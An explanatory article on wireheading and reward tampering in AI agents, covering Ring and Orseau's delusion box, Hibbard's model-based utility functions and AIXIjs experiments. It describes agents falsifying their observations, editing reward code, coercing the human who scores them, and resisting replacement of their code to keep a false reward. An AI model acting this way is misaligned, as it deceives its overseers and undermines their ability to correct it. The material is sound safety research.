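# Model-based utility functions for AI agents and the corruption of the reward generator

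## Agents, histories, rewards and utility functions

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts, receives information back, and chooses its next action to make some number as large as possible over time. The number might be a game score, a company's profit or a rating that a person types in. Designers pick a number that normally rises when the agent does what they want. But the number comes from a sensor, a program or a human judge, and an agent with enough access can interfere with that source to raise the number without doing the work.

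The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed one remedy, the model-based utility function, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent first learns a model of how its surroundings work. It then rates possible futures by the state of the world in that model, such as whether the floor is clean, rather than only by what its sensors report. Hibbard was responding in part to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, whose 2011 thought experiment, the delusion box, suggested that many kinds of agent would choose to falsify their own observations. Later designs have the agent infer the right goal from evidence or judge possible futures by its current goal. Researchers have since tried some of these ideas on trained agents.

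### Utility over histories

Most of the formal work starts from a simple picture, which Hibbard sets out compactly in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Time runs in steps. At each step t the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment and gets back an observation oₜ, with both drawn from finite sets. The observation is everything the agent receives at that step, including any score. The interaction history is the whole record so far:

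h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

The notation ha means the history h followed by an action a, and hao means ha followed by the next observation o. The agent also has an environment model, which gives a probability ρ(o | ha) for each observation o that might follow ha. For example, the model might give the probability that a robot will see the kitchen door if it drives down a corridor.

A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history, the record of the agent's actions and observations. People care about the world itself, but as Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the agent has no other information about how things turned out, so a function of histories is the most general choice available. Using a single number per history does not restrict the agent's preferences much. If they are complete (of any two histories, the agent prefers one or is indifferent)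 and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), some utility function will express them, though they may not be the preferences the designers had in mind.

Later utility counts for less than present utility, as a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The usual way to express this is a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that utility n steps ahead gets the weight γⁿ. This also keeps the total finite: with γ = 0.9, an agent can never collect more than 10, however long it runs. Hibbard's 2012 paper allows any set of weights with a finite sum, but the geometric version is common and easier to follow. The value v of a history is then

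v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha), taking the maximum over actions a

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), summing over observations o

The first equation adds the utility the agent has now to the discounted value of its best next action. The second averages over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. The agent alternates between the two equations to look further ahead, much as a chess player considers a move, the possible replies, and the moves after those. It then takes the action with the highest v(ha). The number of possible continuations grows fast, and with only two actions and two observations it exceeds a million after ten steps.

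A two-step example can be worked out by hand. A robot with a weak battery can sweep or charge at each step, and it observes either "clean" or "dirty". Its utility is 1 after "clean" and 0 after "dirty", and γ is 0.9. We assume that sweeping is always better on the second step, and that its chance of success depends on what happened on the first.

| First action | First observation | Probability | Chance of "clean" after sweeping on step two | Value of this branch |
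|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | clean | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 |
| Sweep | dirty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Charge | dirty | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Sweeping first is worth 0.4 × 1.45 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.688. Charging first is worth 0.81, so the robot charges, even though charging cannot produce a "clean" observation immediately. If the latest observation was "dirty", the value of the present history is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A less patient robot, with γ at 0.5, would sweep first, because sweeping first would be worth 0.56 and charging first 0.45.

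### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

The robot in this example gets its utility from the word "clean" and not from the floor. Reinforcement learning, probably the most familiar way of building agents that learn by trial and error, has the same structure. Each observation splits into two parts, an ordinary observation and a reward rₜ, and the utility of a history is simply the latest reward:

u(h) = rₜ, where t is the length of h

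Using rewards is convenient because nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. Hibbard's example is a DeepMind system that learned to play seven Atari games with the score as its reward and no prior model of any of them. A person can also give the reward, in proportion to how satisfied they are.

The drawback is that a history's utility now depends only on the reward in its last observation. Two histories that end in the same reward have the same utility, even if the floor is spotless in one and filthy in the other. The reward also comes from outside the agent, where the agent's actions may be able to affect it. According to Hibbard, reinforcement learning researchers take the reward as given, as part of the problem the agent has to solve, whereas someone trying to build a safe agent has to treat the utility function as part of the design.

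AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the theoretical limit of a reinforcement-learning agent. It considers every program that would have produced its observations so far in response to its actions, and uses them all to predict what comes next. Before any evidence arrives, a program q of |q| bits gets the weight 2^−|q|, so ten extra bits cut a program's weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI therefore gives most weight to simple explanations, but never rules out a complicated one that fits. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) recounts, no agent can achieve a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. This optimality is relative to the weights. An agent that starts out with some knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to results showing that a badly chosen prior can stop AIXI from ever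 settling on the best actions. No computer can run AIXI, because the search would require knowing which programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case.

AIXI is still useful as a thought experiment. If an agent that learns this well would still falsify its reward, the problem is what it maximises, and better learning will not fix it. But AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend it to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. They do this partly for safety reasons, writing that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

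### Four failures of a cleaning robot

An agent can obtain a reward without earning it in several ways, and a remedy for one can fail against another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates many of them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose such a robot carries a camera that sends each picture both to the robot and to a person in another room, who marks it for cleanliness. A program turns the marks into a reward between 0 and 1, which the robot receives as part of its next observation.

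| Failure | What the robot does | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-delusion | Covers the camera with a photograph of a clean floor | Its own observations |
| Reward generator corruption | Pressures the person into giving higher marks | The person who judges it |
| Reward function tampering | Edits the scoring program so that every mark yields 1 | The rule that computes the reward |
| Gaming a faulty measure | Sweeps the dirt under the carpet | Only the room |

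In each row, the reward the robot receives (the observed reward) differs from the reward it would receive if the score reflected what the designers intended (the true reward). For example, if half the floor is still dirty, the true reward might be 0.5 while the observed reward is 1.

A robot that covers its camera can no longer see where it is going. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this somewhat discourages the agent from covering it, but not if the reward depends on a separate set of observations. For example, if the reward depends on what a person sees through a ceiling camera, the robot can cover that camera and still see through its own.

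Pressure on the person who gives the reward is perhaps the most worrying case. Amodei and colleagues warn that a human in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that human, a danger Hutter himself had raised for AIXI. The term "reward generator" covers whatever issues the reward, so it includes the scoring program, and editing that program is also a form of corruption. A separate name for such editing is useful because protecting code and protecting a person are rather different tasks.

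An agent can sometimes change the underlying program through ordinary actions. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. They use "reward tampering" for any improper influence on the process that produces the reward, whether on the reward function or on the information that goes into it. Every example in the table except the carpet is reward tampering.

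In the carpet example, the camera works, the person judges freely and the program runs as written. The fault is in the measure, which rewards the robot when no dirt is visible, although the designers wanted no dirt. Amodei and colleagues give similar examples. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans may make messes to clean, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.

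The boundary between gaming and tampering is not sharp. One could object that hiding dirt from a camera also gives the person false information, and so belongs with the photograph. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, someone has to decide how far the link between the task and the observation may vary before the change counts as tampering. Hiding dirt under the carpet counts as gaming here because the robot has left the camera and the rest of the scoring process alone.

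The distinction matters mainly because the two problems need different solutions. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues roughly that a faulty measure needs to be replaced with a better one, whereas interference with the measuring requires a design that prevents the agent from gaining control of its own reward. For example, a perfect definition of cleanliness would stop the robot from using the carpet but not from using the photograph.

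"Wireheading" is the most popular term in this area and also the loosest. The word came by way of science fiction, but the idea goes back to earlier experiments on rats. At McGill University in the early 1950s, James Olds noticed that a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the spot where it had last received a current. He and Peter Milner then let rats trigger the current themselves and reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account. The first rat to have a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. In another test, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food could reach mash at the end of either arm of a T-shaped platform, with the current available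 halfway down the right arm. It stopped for the current every time and never got to the food.

Researchers classify even the rat experiment differently. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), treats the rat's lever as a precise counterpart of the delusion box for a reinforcement-learning agent, and so as a case of self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues list the experiment under reward function tampering. Both readings are reasonable, since a current that goes straight into the reward centre could stand for a false signal or for a change to whatever computes the signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply the word "wireheading" to a chess-playing agent that alters its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward.

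The meaning of "reward hacking" also varies. Amodei and colleagues treat it as a generalisation of wireheading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates it with specification gaming. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) distinguishes exploiting badly specified objectives from directly manipulating the reward channel, and uses "wireheading" and "reward tampering" only for the latter. Below, the names of the four failures keep their meanings from the table, and "wireheading" is only a loose label for self-delusion and reward generator corruption.

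## The delusion box: agents that value their own observations

Covering a robot's camera with a photograph is a crude trick that also blinds the robot. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite anything it receives, precisely and without any drawback. As GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* notes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in a set-up with four agents, only one of which learns from rewards.

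### How the box works

The set-up splits the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, such as the office, its floor and the people in it. Between the inner environment and the agent sits the delusion box, and every observation passes through it. The agent's action at each step also has two parts:

a = (d, aₑ)

The part aₑ is an ordinary action in the inner environment, such as driving forward. The part d is a program that the box runs on the incoming observation. If the inner environment produces oₑ, the agent receives

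o = d(oₑ)

At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can replace d with a program that turns "dirty" into "clean", or with one that ignores its input and always outputs the same observation. The inner environment has no access to d.

The agent does not know about the box in advance and has to learn that one part of its action changes what it observes. P is the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as each argument needs. This is a substantial assumption, because an agent that explores badly might never find the box. Such an agent would avoid the box out of ignorance, not because it preferred true observations.

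They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard says the arguments for the three agents that use the box are written formally but are not complete proofs.

All four agents choose actions as described earlier, but they differ in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

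| Agent | Utility of a history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving each time |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly; otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
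| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of the history | Only the step m steps ahead |

### The reinforcement learner

The reward is part of the observation, so a very short program can set the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. The agent still has to weigh this gain against the chance that there is no box. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists and the agent does not use it.

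If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and, at worst, nothing when it does not. Using the box is therefore worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ when the box exists and, at best, 1 when it does not. Leaving it alone is therefore worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will certainly use the box once

P > P r̄ + (1 − P)

P (2 − r̄) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

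With r̄ = 0.6, the threshold for P is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It is only a little over 0.5 for an agent that honestly earns almost no reward, and about 0.95 for one that already averages 0.95. But if the box exists, exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so any agent with r̄ below 1 will eventually cross its threshold.

The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and it may well switch much earlier. The derivation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about a world without one. Suppose instead that the agent expects 0.6 per step in a world without a box, whether or not it submits a program. Trying the box is then worth P + 0.6(1 − P), or 0.6 + 0.4P. This exceeds 0.6 for any P above zero, so the agent would try the box even if it thought one was very unlikely to exist.

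Better prediction does not change the result. Hibbard points out that the argument works for any way of assigning probabilities to observations, not just AIXI's. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, but Ring and Orseau note that this requirement would not prevent the agent from using the box. Using the box does raise expected utility, so such a proof would be correct.

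The reinforcement learner's program can change the reward and pass on everything else untouched, so the agent does not have to blind itself. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. Those abilities matter once something in the world can threaten the agent.

### Goals and predictions

Replacing the reward with a goal does not solve the problem if the goal is a condition on observations. Suppose a robot reaches its goal when it has seen three clean rooms in a row, and cleaning three rooms takes ten steps. The weight halves at every step, so faking three observations is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists, while cleaning the rooms is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If the robot assigns probability P to the box existing, it will fake the observations once P/8 exceeds 1/1,024, that is, once P exceeds 1/128.

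In general, if the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has length n, and the honest route takes l actions, the threshold for P is 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. When the honest route is one step longer, P must exceed one half for the agent to cheat. When the two are equally long, the agent has no reason to cheat under this argument. Most goals worth giving to a machine take far longer to achieve than to fake, so the threshold is usually much lower than one half.

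The prediction-seeking agent gets its utility from correctly predicting what it will observe next. It must understand the world to predict it, but it can learn about the delusion box sooner, so the goal of accurate prediction doesn't necessarily give it a stake in the real world.

The argument relies on the result that each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining environments, counted by their weight in the agent's prior. An agent therefore makes roughly log₂(1/w) errors before it settles on an environment of weight w. Suppose that environments containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, and that the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of one in a million. The agent needs about 4 errors to conclude that a box exists, but about 20 to learn how the office behaves. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent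 programs the box to output something perfectly predictable, such as endless zeros, and stops making errors.

Unlike the reinforcement learner, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observation itself, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau write that the three agents that use the box are interested only in "some inner value". The designers may have meant that value to track the world, but the agents have no reason to keep it doing so.

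### The knowledge-seeking agent

Orseau had proposed the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as a fully autonomous agent, which needs no teacher to define its tasks through rewards. Its utility, −ρ(h), looks odd at first. The quantity ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environment programs that could have produced the history so far. Making it small means ruling out as many of those programs as possible, which is a reasonable definition of learning. (The utility runs from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, but adding 1 to it would not change any decision.)

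Such an agent might try the box to find out what it does, but it gains little from using it after that, because it wrote the program the box runs. If d outputs only zeros, every environment with a box would produce the same zeros, so seeing them rules out none of those environments. With the weights above, the box's output can never lower ρ(h) below 1/16, while real observations of the office can lower it towards one in a million.

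The statement concerns an idealised agent that already knows how the true environment will respond to its actions and uses ρ only to score the results. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly but do not show that it will.

Hibbard notes that the argument also depends on the box being unable to run programs that generate random observations. A program that flips coins would give the agent improbable histories, each with a low ρ(h), so the agent would not need to look at the office.

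The same weakness appears without a delusion box. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a simulator that runs approximations of AIXI and its variants in a web browser. In one experiment, the agent starts next to a tile that emits random observations. Two agents that Orseau defined in 2011, which seek observations to which their models assign low probability, stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. A third agent explored normally because its utility was the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it was in, and noise does not reduce that uncertainty.

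Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the third agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. They show that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. It also explored more of an ordinary maze in one comparison by Aslanides. After 200 steps, it had visited almost 99% of the reachable tiles, averaged over 50 runs, compared with 87% and 73% for the two older agents.

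The revised agent deals with noise, but its only purpose is still to gain knowledge, so it would keep an office clean only as far as cleaning was informative. Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for many kinds of human-designed agent. He warned that a knowledge-seeker would also be prone to harmful actions that serve its purpose indirectly, such as taking resources from people. Ring and Orseau were more optimistic, and concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

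Hibbard's objection seems stronger. An agent could dismantle the office to find out how it was built without deceiving itself, but its owners would not want that. Hibbard's remedy was the model-based utility function, while Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent treat the right utility function as unknown and infer it from evidence.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, the agents could use the delusion box forever because nothing could switch them off. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau drop this assumption and let the environment read and change the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside it does the calculations. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the box, an ordinary action and a new version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next, which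 may differ from the version the agent output.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. It explores only when doing so helps it foresee danger, and it can stop exploring permanently. If it considers it likely enough that action 0 will delete its program for one step, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

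The reinforcement learner behaves in the same way, at least in a special case where only two programs can occupy the agent's place: the original agent and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and always makes the box output a reward of 0. A precursor of the simpleton appears in a companion paper. In the *Simpleton Gambit*, as described on LessWrong, an agent can obtain an extremely high reward, but only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action.

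While its original code is intact, an optimal reinforcement learner programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the environment replaces the code with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so it matches the survival agent's utility function. Both agents weigh the next m steps equally, so they make the same choices. If m is 100 and the agent expects someone to replace its code after 40 steps, its expected total reward is 40, and it can raise that total only by delaying the replacement. The office no longer affects the agent's utility, but the agent has altered only the reward, so it can still see the office and use what it sees to protect itself.

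Within the special case, this argument is close to a proof for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will behave similarly. They also suggest that optimal real-world reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". That claim goes further and depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of 0. If the replacement program also kept the reward at 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. The result is better read as a warning about agents that would lose their false reward if someone else took over their code.

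The other agents are harder to analyse. Using the box blinds the goal-seeker to its real environment, but it may need information about that environment to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first find a safe state, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box for long enough to reach its goal. It might also pursue the goal without the box, unless that looked dangerous. The conflict is sharper for the prediction-seeker, because learning about threats means making the prediction errors it is trying to avoid.

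The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it needs that code to choose actions intelligently. But survival alone is not enough to meet its goal. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent has to stay intact to get that utility, but staying intact does not guarantee observations it failed to predict, so it still has to look for them.

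The outside computer is still an artificial part of the set-up. Orseau and Ring later removed it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where the environment performs all of the agent's computations.

### A demonstration in AIXIjs

All of this is theory about agents that no computer can run, but the simulator by Aslanides includes an early demonstration with a runnable agent. The agent moves through a small maze, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. In the simulator's standard set-up, the dispenser gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75, and each move subtracts 1. The agent does not know where the dispenser is. It keeps a probability for each possible location, updates these as it explores, and plans by sampling possible futures up to six steps ahead.

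Aslanides added one blue tile that permanently changes the agent's sensors if the agent steps on it. Every later observation then includes a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest integer JavaScript can safely represent. The dispenser gives an average reward of 75 per step, so the tile gives more than a hundred trillion times as much.

At first the agent searched for the dispenser as usual. When it came within six steps of the blue tile, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. Afterwards every action brought the same enormous reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

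The blue tile is simpler than the delusion box because it makes one fixed, permanent change, whereas the box runs whatever program the agent writes. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover such an opportunity by itself, which Ring and Orseau assume. The agent's preference for 10¹⁶ over 100 is also unsurprising, since it maximises reward. Aslanides presents the demonstration as an illustration of what the theory predicts.

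Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) knew of no other experimental test of such predictions when they wrote *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They reran the demonstration and added three variants, in mazes from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 tiles. In one variant, the blue tile changed the reward function so that every state gave the maximum reward. The other two made every tile seem to contain gold, one by replacing the agent's observations directly and the other by altering the process that generated them.

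The agent took the opportunity in each case, but in the last two it did so only because Majha and colleagues had made the reward depend on what the agent observed. When the reward arrives as a separate signal, as in the original demonstration, the agent has no reason to falsify the rest of its observation. The agents did not always find the blue tile, because their computing power limited how far ahead they could plan. They went to it consistently once the researchers extended the planning horizon far enough.

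## Hibbard's two small worlds: utility computed from a learned model

The three agents that used the delusion box all maximised something the box could change: a reward, a pattern of observations, or the accuracy of predictions about observations. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's beliefs about the world behind the box.

Hibbard's idea came partly from introspection. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he heard nothing he believed they were resting. He used a mental model of the house to conclude that they were reasonably happy, which mattered to him. If he watched a film on television, he would see and hear events that were not happening, but he would know it was fiction, so it would not change his beliefs about the dogs.

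### From history to model, and from model to utility

The agent starts by choosing a model of its environment. A candidate model q is a short program with some randomness in it. Hibbard mostly uses dynamic Bayesian networks, which are sets of rules that give each variable's next value, or the probabilities of its next values, from the present ones. The agent chooses

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) ρ(q), over all candidate models q

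Here P(h | q) is the probability that the model q produces the observations in h given the actions in h, and ρ(q) = 2^−|q| is the prior weight of q. By Bayes' theorem, λ(h) is the most probable model given the history h.

Suppose the observations so far are 1, 0 and 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 has a 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 chance of producing them, and a program that simulates a fair coin has a 0.125 chance. If the coin program is five bits shorter, its prior weight is 32 times as large, so the agent chooses it. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1s, the biased program is more than 200 million times as likely as the coin program to have produced the data, which far outweighs the factor of 32, so the agent chooses the biased program.

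The chosen model has internal states that the agent may never observe. Let z be a history of those states, such as a record of which parts of the floor were dirty at each step. The designers define a utility u(h, z) for the two histories together. Since the agent does not know z, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), summing over state histories z, with q = λ(h)

Suppose a cleaning robot's model initially gives the floor an equal chance of being clean or dirty, and its camera is right 90% of the time. Its utility is 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty. After it observes "clean", the probability of a clean floor is 0.9, so u(h) is 0.9. If the robot first covers the camera with a photograph of a clean floor, it will also observe "clean". But its model predicts that observation whether the floor is clean or dirty, so the probability and u(h) both stay at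 0.5. A robot whose utility was 1 whenever it observed "clean" would get 1 in both cases.

Unlike AIXI, such an agent could run on a real computer. Hibbard shows that the agent can calculate u(h) in a finite number of steps if the model is a network of this kind and the procedure that connects the goal to the model always halts. No known algorithm always finds the most probable model, so the agent has to settle for a good one, for example by searching only programs up to a certain length.

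### Training, and what the designers must know

The agent has no model at the start, so it can't yet use a model-based utility function. Hibbard gives it a training utility function that makes it explore until some step M, when it switches to its model-based, or "mature", utility function. In his 2015 book, he suggests the knowledge-seeking agent's utility, −ρ(h), as one possible training function. The agent has to try the delusion box during training to learn that the box changes only the agent's observations.

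The theory does not specify a value for M. The agent might choose it by checking how well its model predicts, or designers might estimate it from experience with similar environments. In most real settings the agent should also keep learning after M. Hibbard suggests alternating between the two utility functions, perhaps depending on how accurate the predictions are.

In the 2015 version, Hibbard clarifies that the agent fits its model to the history up to the end of training and uses that same model to judge every future it considers. It therefore cannot make a future look better by assuming that it will later learn a more favorable model.

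Whether designers can write a mature utility function depends on what they know about the environment beforehand. In chess they know the environment completely, so they can program both the model and the utility function from the start. They know that the physical world contains people, buildings and money, but not how the agent's model will represent them. They therefore supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which the agent must match to something in its model, and this matching can fail.

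Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that the alternatives also require knowledge of the environment. A reward that reliably guides the agent already contains significant knowledge about the environment, and nobody can choose a sensible goal over observations without knowing what the observations mean.

### The first world: guessing a hidden variable

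Hibbard's first example has three environment variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step:

sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁, with a 0.01 chance that the result flips

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The last two rules only copy values, so r is what s was one step ago and v is what s was two steps ago. Apart from flips, sₜ = sₜ₋₂ xor sₜ₋₃. The agent's actions do not affect any of the three variables.

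The agent receives two observations, o and p. Normally o shows s and p shows v, while r stays hidden. Each action sets four switches, a, b, c and d. If b is true, o shows c and p shows d instead, so the agent sees whatever it has chosen to see, as in a very simple delusion box. The switch a is the agent's guess at the hidden variable r. The agent's utility is 1 when a equals r, and 0 otherwise.

Without flips, the variables repeat every seven steps:

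| Step | s (observed) | r (hidden) | v (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | true | false |
| 5 | true | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true |

(If all three are false, they stay false until a flip.)

During training, the agent can work out that the world has a hidden state. It sees "true, false" at steps 1 and 4, but different observations follow each time, so the two observed variables can't be enough to determine what comes next. If the agent turns on the box for a few steps and then turns it off, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been if the box had stayed off, so the hidden state must have kept changing while the agent couldn't observe the sequence. Hibbard wrote a short program that tested 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values,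 and only the rules above fitted the sequence.

Hibbard argues that a long enough training period makes the agent very likely to learn the right model, but he does not prove it. The flips might coincidentally happen mostly when a is true, and the agent might then wrongly conclude that a causes them.

An agent with the right model has a good reason to leave the box alone. Since rₜ = sₜ₋₁, an agent that saw s at the last step knows r for certain and scores 1. If b was true, it has to calculate s from the last values it saw, and unseen flips can make the result wrong.

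After one blind step, one possible flip can make the guess wrong, so the chance of error is 0.01. The value of s at the third blind step depends on its value at the first, and a flip may occur at either step. The guess is wrong if exactly one flip occurs, because two cancel out, so the chance of error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198. In general, with n possible flips, the guess is wrong when an odd number occur, which has probability (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2.

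| Consecutive blind steps | Flips that matter | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0388 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.277 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.491 |

The chance of error tends to 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin. The box has no benefit to offset this, because filling o and p with pleasant values does not help the agent guess r. Hibbard uses this to prove that an agent with this model and utility function will never set b to true.

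However, one step without observing the world lowers the agent's utility by only 0.01, so if each observation lowered it by 0.02, the agent would sometimes choose not to observe.

### The second world: a goal about something visible

The first goal might seem protected because it concerns a variable that the agent never observes, so Hibbard's second example uses a goal about a variable that the agent does observe. The variable s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, with r and v acting as a counter that determines when it changes. The agent's only observation, o, shows s unless the agent sets b to true, in which case o shows the agent's own choice c. The agent's utility is 1 when its guess a from the previous step equals s.

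An agent that watches s can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If b is always true, its average utility is 0.5.

Suppose the agent in this world had a utility function based on observations, changed only so that it scored 1 whenever its last guess matched o instead of s. It could then turn on the box, set c equal to its last guess and score 1 at every step. The box would raise its average from 0.875 to 1, whereas for Hibbard's agent it lowers the average to 0.5.

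The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent has seen the current value of s before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's framework, the action at each step comes before the observation, so the agent's latest observation would be one step older. It would then average 0.75, which is still well above 0.5.

The calculation also compares an agent that always watches with one that never does. Because s stays the same for four steps, an agent that knows the counter needs to look only once per cycle, when the value is new, and loses nothing by using the box on the other three steps. The example shows that permanent self-delusion is a bad choice for this agent, but not that the agent will always prefer to look.

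### Why the delusion-box result still stands

Hibbard's utility is still a number computed from the interaction history, and the delusion box changes that history. Ring and Orseau considered only particular functions of the history, so their result does not imply that every such function leads an agent to use the box. Hibbard describes their functions as defined only from observations, while his own also uses the actions. The history records that b was true, and the model implies that o then carries no information about s. Without the actions, the agent could not correct for the box.

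However, an agent that predicts from a model and takes its own actions into account may still use the box. The prediction-seeking agent does so because the box makes its next observation easy to predict. Hibbard's first agent also gets utility for a kind of prediction, but it has to predict r, and the box does not make r easier to predict.

Everitt and Hutter give a short, general version of the argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state w, such as the position on a chessboard, and the agent's delusion, meaning whatever it has done to its own senses. If utility depends only on w, the value of an action is

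V(a) = Σ P(w | a) u(w), summing over inner states w

The delusion drops out of the sum, so the agent gains nothing from it. For example, if sweeping gives a 0.7 chance of a clean floor, it has a value of 0.7 whether or not the robot also covers its camera, as long as covering the camera does not affect the sweeping. If the delusion can change utility by at most ε, it can change the value of each action by at most ε.

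The result holds only if utility does not depend on the delusion, and a utility function over states can depend on it. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is an agent whose utility is the reward after the agent's own distortion. This utility is a function of the state because the state includes the distortion, but it is highest when the agent has fixed the reward at 1. They also assume that the agent takes only one action. Everitt and colleagues later used causal diagrams to analyse longer interactions.

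Hibbard told them that his model-based utility functions were different in spirit from functions of the inner state, but they think a similar argument applies to both. Their theorem covers many more worlds than his examples, but it doesn't address learning the model, a problem that takes up much of his paper.

### How far the two examples reach

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. But he argues more generally that such agents need more accurate estimates of the environment's state to maximise utility, so they have to keep observing it.

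This holds when a better estimate leads to a better decision. Suppose exactly one of two rooms is dirty, with equal probability for each, and a robot has time to sweep only one. A camera that identifies the dirty room 90% of the time raises the chance that both rooms end up clean from 0.5 to 0.9. If the robot can sweep only one particular room, the camera doesn't affect how clean the rooms end up, because it can't change which room the robot sweeps. In both of Hibbard's examples, utility depends on whether a guess matches a variable, so new information about that variable is directly useful.

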